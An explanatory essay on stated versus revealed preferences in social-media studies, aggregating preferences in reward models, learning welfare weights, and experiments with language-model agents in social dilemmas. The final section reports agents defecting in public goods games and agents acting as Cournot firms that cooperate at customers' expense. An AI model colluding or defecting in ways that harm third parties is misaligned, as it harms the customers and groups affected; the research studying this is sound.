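Usage data show only that u(1) is greater than u(0) for the people who use the platform. Because the platforms are free, we can't tell from the data how much greater it is, though we can measure this in an experiment with payments. A company could learn something about the second question by watching how students' usage changes when their friends leave. But u(0) is a non-strategic term, so we can't infer it from a student's own decision to use the platform, and without it we can't answer the third question.

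An AI assistant that inferred a student's rewards from their use of a platform would be right to help that student get back into a locked account. But a university that used the same rewards to decide whether to restrict the platform could make most of its students worse off.

Answers to the second question also show that the students don't only have a coordination problem. In the stag hunt, a hunter who knows that the other will hunt stag needs no payment to do the same. But about 70 per cent of users still wanted to be paid to leave when the researchers were asking the others to leave too. If the students agreed to quit together, many would be tempted to return, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The temptation may be smaller if everyone really leaves, because students answering the question could expect some of the others to refuse the money and stay.

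### How far can we trust the answers?

People who agree to take part in such a study may not be typical. Only 46 per cent of the Instagram users were willing to join. Of those who joined, 57 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39 per cent of those who refused. Across both groups, the figure is about 47 per cent, which is less than a majority.

The TikTok figure depends on the share of non-users in the sample. They made up almost half of the final sample, but only a third of the students who started the survey. If they made up a third of the final sample, the share of students who prefer a world without TikTok would fall from 57 per cent to about half. Even after these corrections, a large number of people would prefer that a product most students use did not exist.

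The stakes in the third question were also low. Each student had a small chance of being the one to decide, and the researchers would carry out the campus-wide deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the university's students. On average, 7 per cent of undergraduates at these universities belonged to the survey company's panel, and no campus-wide deactivation took place. Participants in the Instagram study, however, thought there was a 45 per cent chance of reaching the target, so they may have taken the question seriously. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may come close to deception.

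Answers can depend on how researchers ask the question. When TikTok users answered the second question, a higher opening offer raised the amount they asked for by $9. A third of participants disagreed at least once with the researchers' summary of what their choices implied, but only 5 per cent still disagreed after a second attempt. The 2023 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* cites research in which people's preferences reversed when they valued goods together rather than separately.

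Another weakness of purely hypothetical questions is that people can ignore what they would have to give up. The 2023 version reports that 91 per cent of iPhone owners would prefer a new model every two years instead of every year, but the question did not make them account for the longer wait for a better phone.

As a check, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, which should do little harm to non-users. Only 5 per cent of respondents preferred a world without these apps, and the average user still wanted money in return for everyone giving them up. The method alone therefore probably didn't make the values for TikTok and Instagram negative. But users also valued navigation apps less in the third question than in the first, so some of the drop for social media may come from the method or from a general dislike of phones.

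### Should the group vote?

Defenders of behavioural evidence can accept these results and still prefer behaviour to stated opinions for learning about individual trade-offs. People make real choices every day, with their own time and money at stake, and the records include people who refuse to answer surveys. If a student watches one video to the end and skips another, asking which they prefer may add little. For navigation apps, usage and stated preferences agree.

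The defence is weaker when the question is whether a product should exist. Bursztyn and colleagues reject the standard argument that people must benefit from the existence of a product they choose to use. Earlier studies of social media measured how much a person valued access while others kept using it. Allcott and colleagues found a median value of $100 for Facebook in 2020, but people could value their own access that much and still be willing to pay to have Facebook removed for everyone.

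The alternative is to let people choose between group outcomes, as in the drivers' vote on limiting road B. The third question does this by letting one student decide for everyone. The policy brief suggests that students could agree on collective limits, such as hours without social media. Some of its authors founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks, so they have a financial interest in this remedy.

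As with the drivers, a vote can go against the total of what people would pay. Only 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave, and the median user would need about $10 to agree to it, so a vote among users would keep Instagram. But on average, users would pay $6 for everyone to leave, because those who want this feel more strongly than those who want everyone to stay. If the group goes by the total, everyone should leave.

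The total also treats a dollar as worth the same to every student, although students with less money may offer less for something that matters just as much to them. More survey answers would make the average more precise, but would not show whether the decision should be based on the average, the median or some other measure.

### Can data settle how to add up interests?

Economists have long disagreed about whether adding up different people's utilities makes sense. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts, Arrow held in 1951 that comparing utilities between people has "no meaning", while Harsanyi argued in 1955 for a weighted sum. Arrow also proved that if we know only how each person ranks three or more options, no rule for producing a group ranking can at once respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options without regard to the others, and avoid simply following one person.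 *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that Sen avoided this result by allowing some comparisons between people, so the choice of rule depends on which comparisons we accept.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proposes a definition of comparable utilities that gives their sum an ethical meaning. However, some combinations of people's utilities are not comparable under this definition, so it does not provide a sum for every group.

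AI developers already combine conflicting preferences when they train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual training method implicitly applies a voting rule. With unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any response any score, it ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative.

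Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer response A to response B. If these are the only candidates, A wins. Now add C, a clumsier rewording of B that everyone ranks just below B. A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, so its average win rate is 70 per cent. B now scores higher than A, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two they prefer.

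These comparisons also leave out how much people care. The 60 per cent might prefer A only slightly, while the others find it offensive. And people judge a reply to one user rather than how everyone's assistants should behave, so their feedback can miss the kind of harm that the social-media experiment found.

### Learning how an official adds up interests

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, try to learn the rule itself from past decisions. They consider someone who chooses for a whole group, such as a public health official deciding whether to close schools. Their method assumes that the official ranks outcomes by

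(Σᵢ wᵢuᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where uᵢ is person i's utility, wᵢ is the person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. With p = 1 the official maximises a weighted sum. A lower p gives more importance to people who are badly off, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the worst-off person counts.

Suppose two people have equal weight, and the official prefers utilities of 1 and 1 to utilities of 3 and 0. This means that the official is not maximising the sum of utilities, and that p is below about 0.63. If the official also prefers 4 and 1 to 2 and 2, p must be above 0. Further choices can narrow the range.

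The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people when the weights are known, and slightly faster than the number of people when they are unknown. Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on utilities estimated for 18 people involved in a food-donation service. The researchers chose p and the weights, then used them to generate noisy decisions. With more data and less noise, the learned weights came closer to the chosen ones. The test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but not that a real official follows such a rule.

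The method requires knowing everyone's utilities in advance, and it assumes that the official was at least roughly maximising some measure of welfare. Population-level inference makes a similar assumption about a crowd. This assumption is more plausible for one person who chooses for everyone, although an official may also want to be re-elected.

Even perfect data about the official's choices cannot separate a person's weight from the scale of their utility. With p = 1, for example, doubling Ann's recorded utilities and halving her weight relative to the others leaves every comparison unchanged. A low learned weight may mean that the official cares less about Ann, or that whoever estimated the utilities exaggerated how much is at stake for her.

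*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) uses the Mexican anti-poverty programme PROGRESA to show why the utilities matter. The programme's rule gave priority to indigenous households, but this alone doesn't show that it gave their welfare more weight, because they also benefited more from the programme. After accounting for this larger benefit, the analysis found that the rule implied a welfare weight about 12 per cent lower for indigenous households than for otherwise similar ones.

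Another approach is to ask the public for the weights. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) uses a British survey to do this, and gives an example of how the answers could affect policy. One policy moves 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3 on a scale, and another moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. The median respondent gave an improvement at level 2 twice the weight of one at level 8, so the first policy scores 100,000 points and the second 75,000, even though the second helps more people.

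Respondents disagreed, with estimated aversion to inequality rising from 0.44 in households with incomes below £20,000 to 0.54 in those with £60,000 or more. Using the median answer to resolve this disagreement gives each respondent an equal say, which is itself a choice about how to combine people's views. A learned welfare function can therefore show how an official or a public weighs people's interests, but whether to adopt those weights remains an ethical question.

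### When AI assistants play for people

People increasingly let AI systems act for them, and these systems can face the same conflict between individual and group interests. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this with three small language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model either to be selfish or to care about the group, and asked it to write a strategy for a game and then turn the strategy into code. The models produced 9,216 strategies for three 20-round games.

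In the public goods game, each agent either keeps or contributes one point each round. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among the group. Each agent gets 2 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of 64, a contributor gets back only 1/32 of a point from its own contribution. In the collective risk game, everyone gains 2 points if at least half of the group contributes. In the common pool game, agents harvest a resource that collapses if they take too much.

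Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant. After playing in several groups, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and tended to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The table shows average results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Efficiency is 0 per cent at the lowest possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the highest.

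| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Users with group-minded assistants, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 19% |

The 23 per cent in the collective risk game is no better than the result if nobody ever contributed, which would be about 24 per cent. (The lowest possible total occurs when the group falls one contributor short, because the contributions are then wasted.)

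In the public goods game with large groups, 89 per cent of users ended up with a selfish assistant and earned little more than half what they would have earned if everyone had contributed. A developer who concluded from their choices that they valued selfish assistants would make the same mistake as one who concluded from TikTok visits that people value TikTok.

Language-model agents do not always end up in Nash equilibria. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested agents in two games, one where they shared a network resource and one where they competed as firms in Cournot's model. The agents tended to cooperate rather than reach a Nash equilibrium when the prompts covered several rounds and the context was not zero-sum. Cooperation among Cournot firms comes at their customers' expense. Yao and colleagues note that the results depend on the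 prompt and the model.

Some of this behaviour may be imitation of people, because language models learn from human writing, which contains many accounts of selfishness, fairness and retaliation. In the public goods game, the group-minded strategies from Claude and GPT were closest to cooperating if at least one of three opponents had just cooperated, while Gemini's were closest to requiring all three. These conditional rules could come from human writing, but the experiment had no human players or models trained without human text for comparison.

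The simulated users moved towards selfish assistants because they copied whoever earned more, and in a large group an agent that stops contributing gains almost a full point per round. That gain does not depend on where the agent's strategy came from, so imitating people does not explain the shift. Copies of one model can also do badly just because they reason alike. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents shared a limited resource no better than people or simple programs did, and it cites earlier work on how agents with similar reasoning tend to overuse a resource together and then avoid it together.

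One could test for imitation by keeping a game's familiar story but changing the payoffs so that contributing becomes the best choice even for a selfish agent. An agent responding to its incentives would start to contribute, while one repeating what people usually do in the story would not change its behaviour.
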